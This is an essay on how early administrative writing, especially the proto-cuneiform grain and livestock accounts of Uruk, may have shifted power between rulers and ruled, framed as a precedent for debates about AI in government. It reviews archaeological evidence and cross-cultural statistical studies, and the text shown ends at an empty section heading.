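# How early administrative writing shifted power between rulers and ruled, and what that suggests about AI

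## What early administrative records were, and what it means for power to shift

Administrative writing means written records that people keep to manage goods, land, workers and obligations, as opposed to writing for literature, ritual or display. Most of the oldest surviving writing is administrative. By about 3300 BCE, officials at Uruk, a city in Mesopotamia (roughly modern Iraq), were marking accounts of grain, animals and labourers on clay tablets. For about seven hundred years afterwards, scribes in the region seem to have written little except accounts and lists of words.

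Historians have long asked how far such records helped the first rulers to tax, conscript and control the people under them. Governments have now begun to give AI systems some of the work that scribes and clerks used to do, such as assessing, deciding, drafting, monitoring and enforcing. Some people fear that this could concentrate power, as early writing may have done. To judge that comparison, we need to know what the early records were and what it would mean for power to move from one group to another.

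### From clay tokens to written accounts

Record-keeping is older than writing. From about 8500 BCE or somewhat earlier, people from Iran to Turkey made small clay cones, discs, balls and other simple shapes, which archaeologists call tokens. Denise Schmandt-Besserat, the main proponent of the theory that writing grew out of tokens, argues in *Tokens and Writing* that particular shapes stood for particular goods. On her account, there were fifteen types and 350 subtypes by about 3300 BCE, for goods such as wool, metal, bread, beer and honey.

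The early part of that story is in doubt. Bennison-Chapman (2019), in *Reconsidering “Tokens”*, examined almost 3,000 of these objects from the Neolithic, the age of the first farming villages, and used data from 56 further sites. The objects had many uses, even within a single village. People probably counted with some of them, but the study found no evidence that they belonged to one shared system, or that anyone invented them to keep track of crops and herds.

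The evidence is firmer from about 3500 BCE. Administrators at Uruk, and perhaps slightly later at Susa in western Iran, began to shut tokens inside hollow clay balls, between a golf ball and a baseball in size. They rolled engraved stone cylinders over the wet surface. Each cylinder seal worked as a kind of signature, and because the impressions usually covered the whole ball, it was hard to open one and close it again unnoticed. Maiocchi (2019), in *Writing in Early Mesopotamia*, puts the number of known early balls at roughly 130. Museums are reluctant to break them, so the contents of most are unknown. Administrators also pressed number marks into the outside of some balls, perhaps so that a reader could check the count without breaking the ball.

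A much later find suggests what such a ball might be for. At Nuzi in northern Iraq, around 1400 BCE, Puhishenni put 49 sheep and goats in the care of a shepherd, Ziqarru. Excavators found a clay ball there, reportedly with 49 pebbles inside as tokens, and a tablet bearing the same seal. On Maiocchi's reading, the owner kept the tablet as protection against loss or a swap of animals, while the ball may have gone with the shepherd, who could not read, as protection against a charge of theft. In *The Early Development of the Cuneiform Writing System, and Its Regional Adaptation*, the Oxford cuneiform specialist Jacob Dahl distrusts the find because the pebbles have since been lost, and no record shows that they were ever inside the ball or that their number matched the inscription. If Maiocchi is right, though, a record could also be useful to the weaker party to a bargain.

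Flat tablets marked with numbers and usually seal impressions, but no other signs, appeared at about the same time as the balls or a century later. Then scribes began adding one or two signs to show what they were counting. Dahl thinks this was probably the biggest conceptual change until signs came to stand for sounds. By about 3300 BCE the scribes of Uruk had developed proto-cuneiform, a script of some nine hundred signs that scholars can still only partly decipher. They used it for accounts and did not try to write down full speech. The first secure examples of signs for sounds come from the city of Ur and date from between about 2900 and 2700 BCE.

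The excavated evidence is less tidy than the sequence. At Susa, excavators found clay balls and number tablets in the same room, and even in the same container. Dahl accepts the sequence but expects its steps to overlap. Maiocchi goes further and suggests that the tablets may have complemented the balls rather than simply replacing them.

### Uruk and its tablets

Uruk was very large for its time. Englund, in *Accounting in Proto-Cuneiform*, gives it an area of 200 hectares and a population of perhaps 40,000 or more. Christopher Woods, who edited the University of Chicago Oriental Institute's exhibition catalogue *Visible Language*, puts the population between 20,000 and 50,000 and calls Uruk nearly twice the size of the next largest settlement. Eanna, a sacred precinct of monumental buildings at the city's centre, was also the core of its economy. German archaeologists dug up nearly 5,000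 tablets and fragments at Uruk between 1928 and 1976.

On average, about 85% of the tablets are administrative. They record goods coming in and going out, typically with the quantity, the commodity, and the people or offices involved. A tablet from another collection, dated to about 3100 BCE, seems to record an official transferring fourteen people, possibly slaves, out of a household. The other 15% are lists of words for animals, fish, cities, vessels and official titles, which scribes copied to learn the signs. Englund points out that the proportions changed over time, with word lists making up less than 1% of the oldest tablets and close to 20% of those from the next phase, which began about a century later. So the first users of the script wrote almost nothing but accounts, and the written training material mostly came later.

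### Where else writing began

Most specialists now accept that people invented writing independently in four places: Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica (Mexico and northern Central America). The earliest surviving texts had different purposes in each.

In Egypt the oldest examples, from about 3300 to 3200 BCE, come from a tomb at Abydos. They include about two hundred small bone and ivory tags and more than a hundred inscribed jars, with numbers on the tags and what may be the names of people, places and institutions. Although they look like delivery labels, craftsmen had cut the signs into bone and coloured them with black paste, which is more work than a label needs, and the tomb belonged to a member of the elite. The chapter on these finds in the Oriental Institute catalogue concludes that prestige and ceremony around the new kingship probably mattered more than administration,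 which officials may at first have handled with simpler marks.

Chinese writing first appears around 1200 BCE, at the court of the Shang kings. Diviners heated turtle shells and ox bones, read the answer to a question in the cracks, and afterwards had the question and sometimes the outcome carved beside the cracks. One question was which royal ancestor should receive a specially raised lamb. In Mesoamerica, the early inscriptions, from about 600 BCE or before, are on carved monuments, some of which show captives and sacrificial victims. Nobody can read these inscriptions, but the signs probably stand for names, titles, gods and calendar dates.

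Scribes in Iran, by contrast, borrowed the idea of writing from Uruk. Around 3100 BCE they developed their own script, proto-Elamite, and Dahl counts only two or possibly three surviving texts in it that are not administrative. The script soon died out. Some large states had no writing at all. The Inka, for example, ran their Andean empire with records kept on knotted cords.

The evidence that accounts came first is clear only for Mesopotamia and the neighbouring region that borrowed from it. Scholars still dispute whether administrative need prompted the invention of writing everywhere, or even in Mesopotamia.

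### What lasted and what did not

This pattern may partly reflect what people wrote on. Clay tablets hardened quickly in the Mesopotamian heat and can last for millennia, while papyrus, bamboo, wood and bark mostly rot. Some scholars therefore argue that early officials in Egypt, China and Mesoamerica also kept accounts, on materials that have since perished. Woods, in the Oriental Institute catalogue, finds the idea compelling in many ways but admits that the evidence is entirely circumstantial. Dahl is much more critical of a similar proposal, that the inventors of writing in Mesopotamia also used materials now lost, because no tangible evidence supports it. It is probably best to leave the question open, since the lack of a surviving Shang tax list from 1200 BCE is only weak evidence that such lists didn't exist and no evidence that they did.

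Clay tablets also give a distorted record. Hans Nissen, who began the project to publish the Uruk texts, explains on the Cuneiform Digital Library Initiative's page *The Late Uruk Period* how the tablets reached the places where archaeologists found them. An account of barley deliveries was useful for checking on a granary only for a while. Officials probably threw such tablets out at regular intervals, and builders later used waste from the dumps, including ash, bones and broken pots, to level the ground under new buildings. As a result, most of the Uruk tablets are broken, nobody can match them to the buildings around them, and even their dates are approximate. Historians can often tell what an official was counting, but not which office the official worked in.

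Surviving records are also biased towards a state's final years. Dahl suggests that excavators mostly find archives from the last decade or so, because officials had already recycled the older ones. Hardly any tablets survive from the early years of the Third Dynasty of Ur (about 2100 to 2000 BCE), when the kingdom was expanding, but a great many survive from the years when it was stable or shrinking. Someone who only counted tablets would conclude that the bureaucracy grew until the state collapsed, when some of that growth may only reflect which tablets survived. Dahl also considers the possibility that the growth was real, and that states under stress kept more records.

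Even a complete archive would have left out a great deal. Dahl finds it remarkable that none of the almost 5,000 Uruk texts refers to the construction of the city's monumental buildings, which must have taken an enormous amount of labour. Maiocchi notes that herders who moved with their flocks also seldom appear in the written sources. Because nearly all the early accounts come from institutions, they record farmers and labourers as quantities that somebody owed or received. They also omit anything these people hid from officials.

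### Capacity, concentration and three directions of change

Saying that records made a state "stronger" can mean that they increased its capacity or that they concentrated power. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, whoever benefits from them. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people must consent or cooperate before a decision takes effect.

Suppose the households of a town vote every year on whether to repair the canal. They always vote yes, but the work always stops halfway because the grain to feed the diggers is spread across a dozen stores and nobody knows how much there is. Then the town hires a scribe. With a list of what each store holds, the steward can ration the grain, and the diggers finish the canal. The town's capacity has risen, but power has not concentrated, because the repair still needs the vote and the diggers can still refuse to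 work. If the steward can also use the list to catch households that hold back their share of the grain, the town no longer depends on their goodwill to collect it, and power starts to concentrate as capacity rises. Power can also concentrate while capacity falls, as when a strongman abolishes the vote and drives away the scribe, and the town gets less done.

Power can also move in more than one direction, and accounts of early writing often run three different shifts together.

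Power shifts from the ruled to their rulers when farmers find it harder to hide part of the harvest, slip away before the labour season, or bargain over what they owe. If records had this effect, we would expect rulers to have taken more from the same fields and people, or faced less evasion, after records were introduced.

Power can move from local elites and officials to the centre. A granary keeper who alone knows what is in the store can skim from it or do favours with it, and the ruler has to put up with this. This is a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of making someone act on your behalf when they know more than you do about what they are doing. A second copy of the accounts in the capital weakens the keeper's position. The farmers need not lose anything, and may even gain if the keeper had been taking more from them than the ruler asked. Evidence of this shift includes audits,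 penalties for officials and reports sent upwards, none of which proves that ordinary people lost power.

Power can also move from many rulers to few, as when a king takes over decisions that once needed the agreement of a council or of several leading families. Ordinary subjects may hardly notice the difference. Tablets are poor evidence for this kind of change, as those from Uruk show. Scribes there copied a ranked list of some 140 official titles and occupations, which opens with a title that a much later text translates as "king". Some of the titles appear in accounts of goods handed out, but according to Dahl those at the very top never do. Many accounts put another official first, the EN, whom most scholars take for the ruler but who never comes first in the ranked list. Yet excavators have found no building that suggests a single seat of power, except perhaps from the end of the period.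 The tablets show that some people at Uruk ranked far above others, but not how many of those people had to agree before anything was done.

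## How a clay account made goods, time and people countable

Whoever held power at Uruk, the people in charge of its grain and animals could not be in every storehouse and sheepfold at once, so they needed a way to know what had come in and gone out. A tablet from about 3200 to 3000 BCE, less than four centimetres across, is one of the simplest surviving solutions. On the front a scribe recorded 25 nanny goats and 5 billy goats, followed by signs that probably name the person or office involved, and on the back the total, 30 small cattle. CDLI's online catalogue entry, *MSVO 4, 61 (P005463)*, renders these signs as "Lord KURAD". Scribes usually set out grain accounts in the same way, although according to *Unusual Accounting Practices in Archaic Mesopotamian Tablets* the total sometimes comes first.

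The tablet records the breakdown, the total and the name together, whereas thirty tokens in a bag would have recorded only the number of goats. Somebody who was not there could use the tablet to check the sum and know whom to ask about it.

### One sign, several values

Goats can be counted one by one but grain has to be measured, so scribes used different sets of number signs for different goods. They pressed the signs into the clay with the round ends of two styluses, generally using the thicker one for larger numbers. The same sign could have several values. A small circle meant ten in a count of separate items, such as ten pots of butter oil. In a grain account it meant six basic units, or about 150 litres of barley in total by Englund's estimate, and in a land account it meant a field of about 6 hectares. Readers knew which value to use from the goods named beside the number.

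Scribes used more than one system even for counting separate objects. For animals and jars of beer, the signs went up from 1 to 10, 60, 600 and 3,600. For bread and other dry grain products, they went from 1 to 10, 60, 120 and 1,200. Nobody has adequately explained where either system came from.

Modern scholars long assumed that the circle meant ten in grain accounts too, so they misread those accounts. The mathematician Jöran Friberg corrected the mistake in 1978–79. Englund expects that the two main systems, one for counting objects and one for measuring grain, will also turn up among the tokens still sealed inside clay balls. If so, the arithmetic is older than writing, and writing added a way to set several kinds of number side by side and label them.

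### Working through a school exercise

MSVO 4:66, a tablet possibly from the city of Larsa and now in Baghdad, did the most to establish how grain accounts work. It measures 11.5 by 6.5 centimetres and seems to be a school exercise. Each entry gives a number of items, either dry grain products or jars of beer, followed by the amount of grain needed to make them. The table below uses the signs transcribed in CDLI's *MSVO 4, 66 (P005468)* and the rates Englund worked out. One unit of grain is about 25 litres, a sixth of the 150 litres above.

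| Entry | Items | Grain per item (units) | Recomputed grain | Grain written on the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry product 1 | 60 | 1/5 | 12 | 12 |
| Dry product 2 | 120 | 1/10 | 12 | 12 |
| Dry product 3 | 120 | 1/15 | 8 | 8 |
| Dry product 4 | 300 | 1/20 | 15 | 15 |
| Dry product 5 | 600 | 1/25 | 24 | 24 |
| Dry product 6 | 6,000 | 1/30 | 200 | 200 |
| Beer 1 | 120 | about 1/4 | about 30 | 31 1/5 |
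| Beer 2 | 180 | 1/5 | 36 | 36 |
| Beer 3 | 300 | 1/15 | 20 | 20 |

On the back, the scribe correctly totalled the first five dry products as 1,200 items and 71 units of grain. The 6,000 small items are listed separately, with 200 units, and the beers come to 600 jars and 87 1/5 units. The grand total of 358 1/5 units, or roughly 9,000 litres, is the correct sum of the three grain amounts.

The last line gives 52 1/5 units of something that scribes measured with a different set of signs. Englund takes the grand total to be flour and this last figure to be malt for the beer. Three fifths of the beer figure is 52.32, so the scribe may have used that rate and rounded down, but that rate does not appear on the tablet.

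The first beer is the only entry that does not work out exactly. At a quarter of a unit per jar, 120 jars need 30 units, but the entry gives 31 1/5. The scribe may have made a mistake or used a rule that nobody has recovered. The extra 1 1/5 units were carried into the subtotal and then the grand total. The beer rates are also less certain than the others. The first five dry products are named after the fraction of a unit each contains, but the signs for the beers are pictures of jars, so their rates can only be found by dividing the grain by the number of jars.

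The same sums show that Friberg was right about the grain signs. The three subtotals contain five, two and three of the sign for one unit, ten in all. The grand total has only four, but it has one extra of the next sign up. Six of the smaller sign must therefore have equalled one of the larger. If the larger sign had been worth ten, the scribe would have had none of the smaller ones left over.

Once the scribe had converted 6,000 small loaves and 300 jars of beer into grain, an administrator who had never visited the bakery could add and compare them. The small loaves, for example, took more grain than everything else on the list combined. The administrator could also work out in advance how much flour and malt a new order would need. If the storekeeper reported that 380 units had gone out to make these goods, nearly 22 of them would need explaining. An experienced steward might have remembered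 some of this, but could not easily have passed it on for someone else to check. MSVO 4:66 shows that scribes could do the calculation, but not that anyone used it to catch a dishonest storekeeper.

Pupils probably had to practise such conversions. Englund (2024), in *Erlenmeyer archaic*, describes a second model account, which lists cereal products and the groats and malt needed to make them. Englund also suggests that the idea of measuring one good's value in terms of another may have begun with these accounts. It is unclear, though, whether the grain figures were values or just quantities of ingredients. There is no clear sign that anyone in this period measured value in silver, or even recorded weights.

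### From receipts to larger accounts

Working accounts came in two main sizes. The smaller tablets, up to about eight centimetres on each side, are receipts, bills and records of simple transfers. They list the goods and the people involved, often with their offices and places, and sometimes include a sign for what was happening to the goods. The larger tablets are rarer and can be two or three times the size. Scribes used them to bring many entries together.

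MSVO 1:93, from Jemdet Nasr in Iraq, is a larger account in much the same format as the school exercise. It first lists dry grain products and beer, each with the grain required. A double line follows, which Englund reads as the point where the scribe turned to a different set of receipts. Below the line, the account lists animals, butter oil, textiles, processed fish and strings of dried fruit. Other signs record the type of transaction (apparently the issue of rations), the place or office responsible, and the period covered. The exercise lacks these details, presumably because its quantities were invented for practice.

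In another group of tablets from Jemdet Nasr, Englund traced entries for 27 dependent labourers from the smaller records to a larger one and found none missing. A summary is much more useful if someone can trace its figures back to the original transactions. Officials could also combine tablets without damaging them, which they could not do with tokens sealed in a ball. With summaries from several offices, or from one office in different years, they could compare places they had never seen.

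### Thirty days and a bowl of grain

To plan ahead, administrators also had to count time, but lunar months are irregular. Each lasts 29 or 30 days in no simple order, and twelve make about 354 days, so a lunar calendar needs a thirteenth month about every three years to keep up with the seasons. Accountants avoided these irregularities by treating every month as 30 days and every year as twelve months, or 360 days.

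CDLI's *MSVO 4, 27 (P005429)* (2018) describes a clay account in which one entry has a sign for 24 months, a picture of a bowl, and four of the small circles used for grain. The four circles stand for 24 units, one for each month. Each unit is 30 daily rations, so the entry covers 720 rations. A second figure adds a tenth of that, 72 rations, under a sign that CDLI translates as "the cut".

The bowl in the picture is the bevelled-rim bowl, which was made of clay in a standard size. Brack-Bernsen, in *The 360-Day Year in Mesopotamia*, gives its average capacity as 0.8 litres, close to a thirtieth of a 25-litre unit (0.83 litres). Englund infers from the regular link between the bowl sign and the thirtieth part that the basic unit of grain was one labourer's ration for a month. The bowl's capacity is less certain than the fraction it represents. Scott, in *Against the Grain*, gives it as two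 litres, which would make a month's ration 60 litres, but the unit would still hold thirty bowls.

If Englund is right, officials could tell how many people a store of grain would feed, and for how long, almost without calculating. A store of 360 units would feed 360 labourers for a month or 30 labourers for a year. Scribes sometimes planned over long periods. Two accounts from Jemdet Nasr calculate a small daily issue of grain, about five litres in one case, over three years. Englund thinks these were probably regular temple offerings, since it is hard to see why else anyone would calculate such a small issue so far ahead.

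People did not necessarily live by the 360-day year. In the better understood records of about 2100 BCE, officials calculated with 30-day months while festivals followed the moon. Brack-Bernsen thinks people probably did the same in the proto-cuneiform period, but admits that no text proves it. Rounding months to 30 days could increase the work demanded of people. In one of the later accounts, officials charged 36 women with 12,960 days of work for a year, about 200 more than the women could have worked in twelve lunar months. But the rounding could also favour workers, because a ration calculated for 30 days went slightly further in a month of 29.

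### Legibility and what it discards

These accounts increased what the political scientist James Scott called legibility, which is how far a state can see, count and compare the people and resources it governs. In *Seeing Like a State*, he applied the term mainly to modern states, whose officials introduced surnames, standard measures and land registers partly so that they could tax and conscript people they had known little about. Legibility also depends on who is looking. The bakers already knew what they had baked, but the account let someone who didn't know count the bread and compare it with the beer.

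Scott also makes a stronger claim, that "certain forms of knowledge and control require a narrowing of vision". To manage forests for timber, officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony ignored nearly everything else in them, including the fruit, the leaves that villagers fed to cattle and the bark used in medicines. Scott compares such simplifications to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official.

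The scribe of MSVO 4:66 could add up different goods only by reducing them to the grain they required. The first entry is 60 large items and the second is 120 items half the size, but both need 12 units of grain. Adding them removed that difference. The subtotal of 71 units could have come from many other mixtures of bread, and nobody could tell from the grand total alone that there was any beer. The details were still on the other side of the tablet, but an official who received only the summary could not check them.

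So Scott is right that adding unlike things means ignoring some of their differences, but the scribes still had to choose which ones to ignore. They could have converted bread and beer into days of work, which would have given a high value to a product that used little grain but took a long time to make. They converted them into grain instead, which is what an administrator in charge of a grain store would most want to know about.

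The account also leaves out who ground the flour, how long the brewing took, whether the bread was good, and whether the people who ate it had enough. The figures for grain seem to come from multiplying by a fixed rate rather than measuring what anyone used. If a baker spoiled some of the flour, or made the loaves a little small and kept the rest, the entry would be the same. Somebody would have had to weigh the loaves or measure what was left in the store to notice. The method had the same limits when scribes applied it to people, whom they sorted by sex and age in much the same format as livestock.

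Modern readers understand less of these accounts than the scribes did. Brack-Bernsen considers only the numbers and the signs for time certain, and CDLI lists the language of MSVO 4:66 as undetermined. The quantities are therefore much more certain than the words "bread", "flour" and "malt", which scholars infer from the pictures, the number signs and what they know of later baking and brewing. The accounts may look simpler than they are because nobody can yet read all their detail.

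Legibility is not oppressive in itself. In a debate with Scott in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people from local disorder if it cannot see them. Scott accepts that the same simplifications can help a government relieve the poor as well as tax them. As with the canal town's list of grain stores, much depends on who holds the records and what others can still refuse.

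Legible records can also be inaccurate. In *Against the Grain*, Scott writes that an inventory soon goes out of date, and warns that officials forge and adjust documents for their own benefit or to please their superiors. An administrator who relied on the tablets therefore needed a steady supply of new reports, many of which had to come from the bakers, herders and storekeepers whose work the accounts were supposed to check.

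## Whether writing built the state or the state built writing

An administrator who could make bakers and storekeepers send in reports must already have had some authority over them. Perhaps Uruk had a working government before it had writing, and its officials developed writing to keep up with work they were already doing. Or perhaps writing let a few people manage so much more grain and labour that they became a government. Both could also have happened, with a stronger administration producing more records, which strengthened it further. If writing only recorded power that rulers already had, it would be a poor precedent for fears about AI.

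### Control, bookkeeping and ceremony

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe, writing in the 1930s and again in 1950, thought that writing began as a way to manage surplus. Farmers produced more than they ate, temples collected the extra, and the priests who managed it needed records that their colleagues could read. Childe listed writing among ten features that distinguished the first cities from villages. On this view the state produced writing, although writing then had effects of its own. *Writing and the State*, by Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, quotes Childe's remark that writing allowed clerks with time to spare to develop arithmetic, geometry and astronomy.

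The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss took a darker view, arguing in his memoir *Tristes Tropiques* (1955) that the first function of writing was to make it easier to enslave people. He pointed out that people had learned to farm, herd and make pots without it, and that it appeared alongside cities and empires. Dahl quotes a narrower statement from 1961, in which Lévi-Strauss said that writing was invented so that a state bureaucracy could control goods. The Uruk tablets fit this narrower claim well, but they are much weaker evidence for the claim about enslavement, because officials can keep track of their own granary without gaining any power over the people who fill it.

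Jack Goody, a British anthropologist, argued in 1986 that writing helped rulers see and collect the produce of economies that depended on storable crops. Scott goes further in *Against the Grain*. He finds it almost impossible to imagine even the earliest states without some systematic way of recording numbers, partly because he thinks they lived by taxing grain. But he counts the knotted cords of the Inka as such a system, so a state that kept records without a script does not refute his claim.

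Someone who starts with Egypt or China will probably see the question differently. If the first Egyptian signs honoured a king and the first Chinese ones recorded a king's questions to his ancestors, both places already had kings when writing began. The Egyptologist Juan Carlos Moreno García, cited by Benati and colleagues, contrasts Mesopotamia, where early writing was used to manage the property of rather impersonal institutions, with the Maya and Aztecs, who used it to boast of their rulers' rank and family connections. In *The Evidence for Early Writing* (1995), Nicholas Postgate, Tao Wang and Toby Wilkinson answered this sort of contrast by arguing that there were also everyday records, which have since rotted. They may be right, but we cannot learn from lost records whether the accounts came before or after the kings.

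A few scholars doubt that writing began with bookkeeping even in Mesopotamia. Jean-Jacques Glassner, a French specialist in cuneiform, argues that some early signs stand for abstract ideas that no accountant would have needed, and looks for their origin in divination. Dahl answers that the oldest known Mesopotamian texts about divination are some 1,500 years younger than the Uruk tablets. So many clay tablets survive from the region that a gap this long counts against Glassner's view, and bookkeeping remains the better explanation there.

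### Comparing the dates

It is hard to settle the question by checking whether states or writing came first, because scholars disagree about what counts as a state. In *Historical Government*, a survey of how governments began and developed, Heldring (2025) notes that most modern definitions follow the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a state successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. Few ancient societies would meet that definition, so archaeologists look for physical signs, such as large differences in wealth, public buildings, and settlements ranked from villages to towns to a capital.

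Some scholars treat writing as a sign of a state. Societies that wrote are then more likely to be called states, so it is circular to cite the link between writing and states as evidence that one led to the other.

The table below sets Heldring's dates for five of the traditional first states beside the dates of the earliest surviving writing in each region.

| Region | First state | Earliest surviving writing |
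|---|---|---|
| Southern Mesopotamia (Uruk) | 4000–3700 BCE | about 3300 BCE |
| Western Iran (Susa) | about 3800 BCE | about 3100 BCE (proto-Elamite) |
| Egypt | about 3100 BCE | 3300–3200 BCE |
| Northern China (Erlitou) | 1900–1800 BCE | about 1200 BCE |
| Southern Mexico (Oaxaca) | about 300 BCE | about 600 BCE or before (Mesoamerica as a whole) |

States appeared several centuries before writing in Mesopotamia, Iran and China, but after it in Egypt and Mexico. Some of these gaps are uncertain. The date for the Egyptian state is that of a kingdom covering much of the country, but whoever was buried with the inscribed labels at Abydos was already powerful. Some scholars think that Shang writing is too sophisticated to have been new in 1200 BCE, and that people at Erlitou must have written on something that has not survived.

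The Mesopotamian gap is the hardest to explain away, because excavators have found the clay balls and number tablets that came before the script. If Heldring's dates are roughly right, writing cannot have founded the state at Uruk, though it could still have changed what kind of state it was. According to Heldring, scholars used to picture early Uruk as something like a modern bureaucracy, but many now think that separate communities ran it together and that its officials acted for their own communities rather than for a central ruler. Such a loose arrangement might have existed for centuries before written accounts helped a smaller group take charge.

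Heldring also looked at how the first states were organised, using Seshat, a database that codes historical societies for features such as writing, government buildings and full-time bureaucrats. Most of the eight traditional first states had some writing, but most had no recorded full-time bureaucrats or professional military officers. The same was largely true of 51 other early societies that scholars do not usually list as first states. So a society could apparently have writing without much of a bureaucracy. The coding is a reason for some caution, though, because Uruk scores very low for organised government even though its officials left thousands of accounts.

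### Did scarcity lead to writing at Uruk?

Childe's account and most later ones connect writing with growth. As cities became larger and richer, officials had more to keep track of. Dahl suggests that at Uruk it may have been the other way round.

In the centuries before 3300 BCE, settlements with Uruk-style pottery, seals and buildings appeared across Syria, southern Turkey and western Iran. Archaeologists call them colonies, although nobody is sure whether their founders were traders, migrants or something else. Excavators have found tokens, clay balls and number tablets at many of them, but no proto-cuneiform tablets. By the time scribes at Uruk developed that script, the colonies seem to have disappeared or lost contact with the city. Dahl proposes that Uruk then had fewer resources, and that officials needed closer accounts to manage what was left.

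Some later cases point the same way. Scribes in the city-state of Lagash wrote more in its final years, when it had shrunk greatly. The bureaucracy of the Babylonian kings who succeeded Hammurabi expanded as outside pressure increased. In the last years of the Third Dynasty of Ur, officials recorded the recycling of precious materials in more detail than ever before. However, the better survival of late archives could explain all three cases.

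Dahl admits that the proposal is difficult to prove. The early excavators at Uruk did not count the broken pottery, and a count might have given some idea of whether the city was getting richer or poorer. The accounts deal mainly with local food and animals. The early ones never mention the timber, metal and stone that most scholars think the colonies supplied, so they do not show whether Uruk ran short of these materials.

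Other evidence suggests growth. Benati and colleagues describe the southern cities as expanding after about 3100 BCE. They cite Englund's estimate that the later phase of proto-cuneiform records about ten times as much farming as the earlier one. That could mean farms produced more, or only that scribes recorded more of what they produced. Dahl and Englund could also both be right, if a city lost its foreign trade and made up for it by farming more land at home. Scarcity is therefore a possible but unestablished explanation for writing at Uruk.

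### Following 32 settlements over time

The arguments so far depend on a handful of places. Benati and colleagues tried to measure the effect of writing across 32 political centres in southern and northern Mesopotamia and western Iran. They collected data at fifty-year intervals from 3450 to 2900 BCE, which gives at most 384 observations.

In *Writing and the Early State*, Carugati and Benati first planned a simpler comparison between 15 states in the south, where writing developed, and 15 in the north, where it did not. But the climate became drier during this period, which turned southern marshes into good farmland and made life harder in the north, where crops depended on rain. With a simple comparison, they could have mistaken the effects of the climate for effects of writing.

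The fuller study therefore compares each place with itself before and after proto-cuneiform appeared there. It also controls for temperature, rainfall, and any change that affected all the places in the same half-century.

Nobody can measure tax revenue or count officials in most of these settlements, so the study uses proxies. It treats government buildings and the size of the largest monument as evidence of the ability to raise labour and resources. Its evidence for a bureaucracy with several levels is seals that show scenes of authority or administration, and images of the "priest-king", a bearded man in a net skirt whom scholars take for a ruler or chief ritual official. City walls and metal weapons are its proxies for military strength.

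After a place adopted writing, it tended to have more and larger government buildings and more of both kinds of image. Benati and colleagues found similar results when they compared each measure with whether the place had writing fifty years earlier, which makes it a little less likely that the buildings came first. Writing had no clear connection with walls or weapons. Those were associated with the simpler tablets that came before proto-cuneiform, perhaps because defence had been a priority earlier.

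This last result does not fit easily with the idea that writing developed as an instrument of force, but it is not strong evidence against it. Walls mostly protect people from outsiders, and a steward with a good list of workers may need less armed force to control them.

### Temples or tablets?

A more serious difficulty with the results is that local elites chose whether to adopt writing, and whatever led them to choose it may also have led them to build. Benati and colleagues therefore examined which places adopted it. Neither distance from Uruk nor size predicted adoption well. The best predictor was whether religious elites governed the place. The study found no sign that places with more secular rulers adopted writing in this period.

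Accounting for religious rule and the other possible causes of writing's adoption eliminated the link between writing and every measure of state capacity except scenes of authority or administration on seals.

Two explanations would fit this result. In the first, temples adopted writing, which then let them organise more labour and put up larger buildings. Adjusting for temple rule would hide this effect, because temples and tablets nearly always occur together. In the second, temples also had writing, but they already had many workers to call on and would have built just as much without it.

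Benati and colleagues prefer the first story. They argue that northern leaders relied on relatives and personal obligations, while southern temples brought together many unrelated people and needed a formal way to make them keep their commitments. This is plausible, but the statistics don't show which story is right. Secular towns that used writing would help separate the effect of writing from that of the temples, but the sample seems to have none.

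Even the result that survives is less impressive than it looks. Officials pressed their seals into clay tablets and the balls that held tokens, and many of the images are known only from these impressions. A place that kept more records would therefore tend to leave more pictures of administration, whether or not it had more administrators. Similarly, digging up a monumental centre is likely to uncover both the large buildings and any tablets thrown away nearby, while digging among ordinary houses may uncover neither. Benati and colleagues discuss such biases only briefly, and had not finished the technical appendix meant to address them.

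The dates are also too uncertain for a study that moves in steps of fifty years. At the end of one phase, the people of Uruk levelled the buildings in the Eanna precinct and put up new ones. Scholars use the shapes of the signs to date nearly all the oldest tablets to before the rebuilding, but Dahl points out that in theory every one of them could be later. In that case, people would have built Uruk's earlier monuments without proto-cuneiform.

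### Writing and states around the world

In 2021, the political scientist David Stasavage studied writing and states across the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists selected from around the world. According to Benati and colleagues, he found that writing was about as closely associated with the presence of a state as land suitable for cereals was. Societies with writing were also more likely to have bureaucrats and formal taxes.

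But most observations in the sample date from 1800 to 1950 CE. By then, nearly every society that wrote had borrowed its script, often from a neighbouring empire, a missionary or a colonial government. The sample can show that states and writing tend to occur together, but not how officials at Uruk, who had nobody to copy, came to write or what happened to their city when they did.

Related societies create a further problem. The French, Spanish and Italians all have states and writing, but they inherited a good deal from Rome and from each other, so counting them as three separate cases would exaggerate the connection between states and writing. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, tried to allow for this by placing societies on a family tree of the world's languages. They matched 868 cultures to the tree but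 had data on writing and taxes only for the smaller sample that Stasavage used. They counted a society as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community, a definition that does not depend on writing.

They then ran two versions of a computer model in which societies gain and lose features such as writing along the branches of the tree. In one version, a society's chance of gaining writing is the same whether or not it is a state. In the other, the chance may differ. They compared the two versions using a Bayes factor.

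### What a Bayes factor means

A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data if one explanation is true, divided by their probability if a rival explanation is true. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in a row. A two-headed coin would always do this, while a fair coin would do it on average once in 32 tries, so the Bayes factor in favour of the two-headed coin is 32.

Bayes factors can be enormous, so researchers often report them as logarithms, as Opie and Atkinson do. They treat a value above 2 as positive evidence, 5 to 10 as strong and above 10 as very strong. These cut-offs are for twice the natural logarithm of the ratio. On that scale, the value for the coin is about 6.9, and a value of 10 means that the data are about 150 times as probable under one explanation as under the other.

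The score for taxes and writing was 19.9, a ratio of about 21,000 to 1. The score for writing and states was 48.4, a ratio of more than 30 billion to 1.

A Bayes factor compares only the explanations it is given. Five heads in a row count strongly against a fair coin, but they do not prove that the coin has two heads, because it might be weighted or the person tossing it might be cheating. Similarly, a score of 48.4 means that a model in which writing and states are connected fits the data far better than one in which they are not, but it does not show why they are connected.

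In the raw counts, 12 of the 30 societies with taxes had writing, compared with 5 of the 53 without taxes. Of the 27 states, 21 had writing, compared with 16 of the 147 societies that were not states. Writing was much more common among states, but six states had none. Opie and Atkinson say they are less certain of the tax result, which rests on only 83 societies.

### Which way the influence ran

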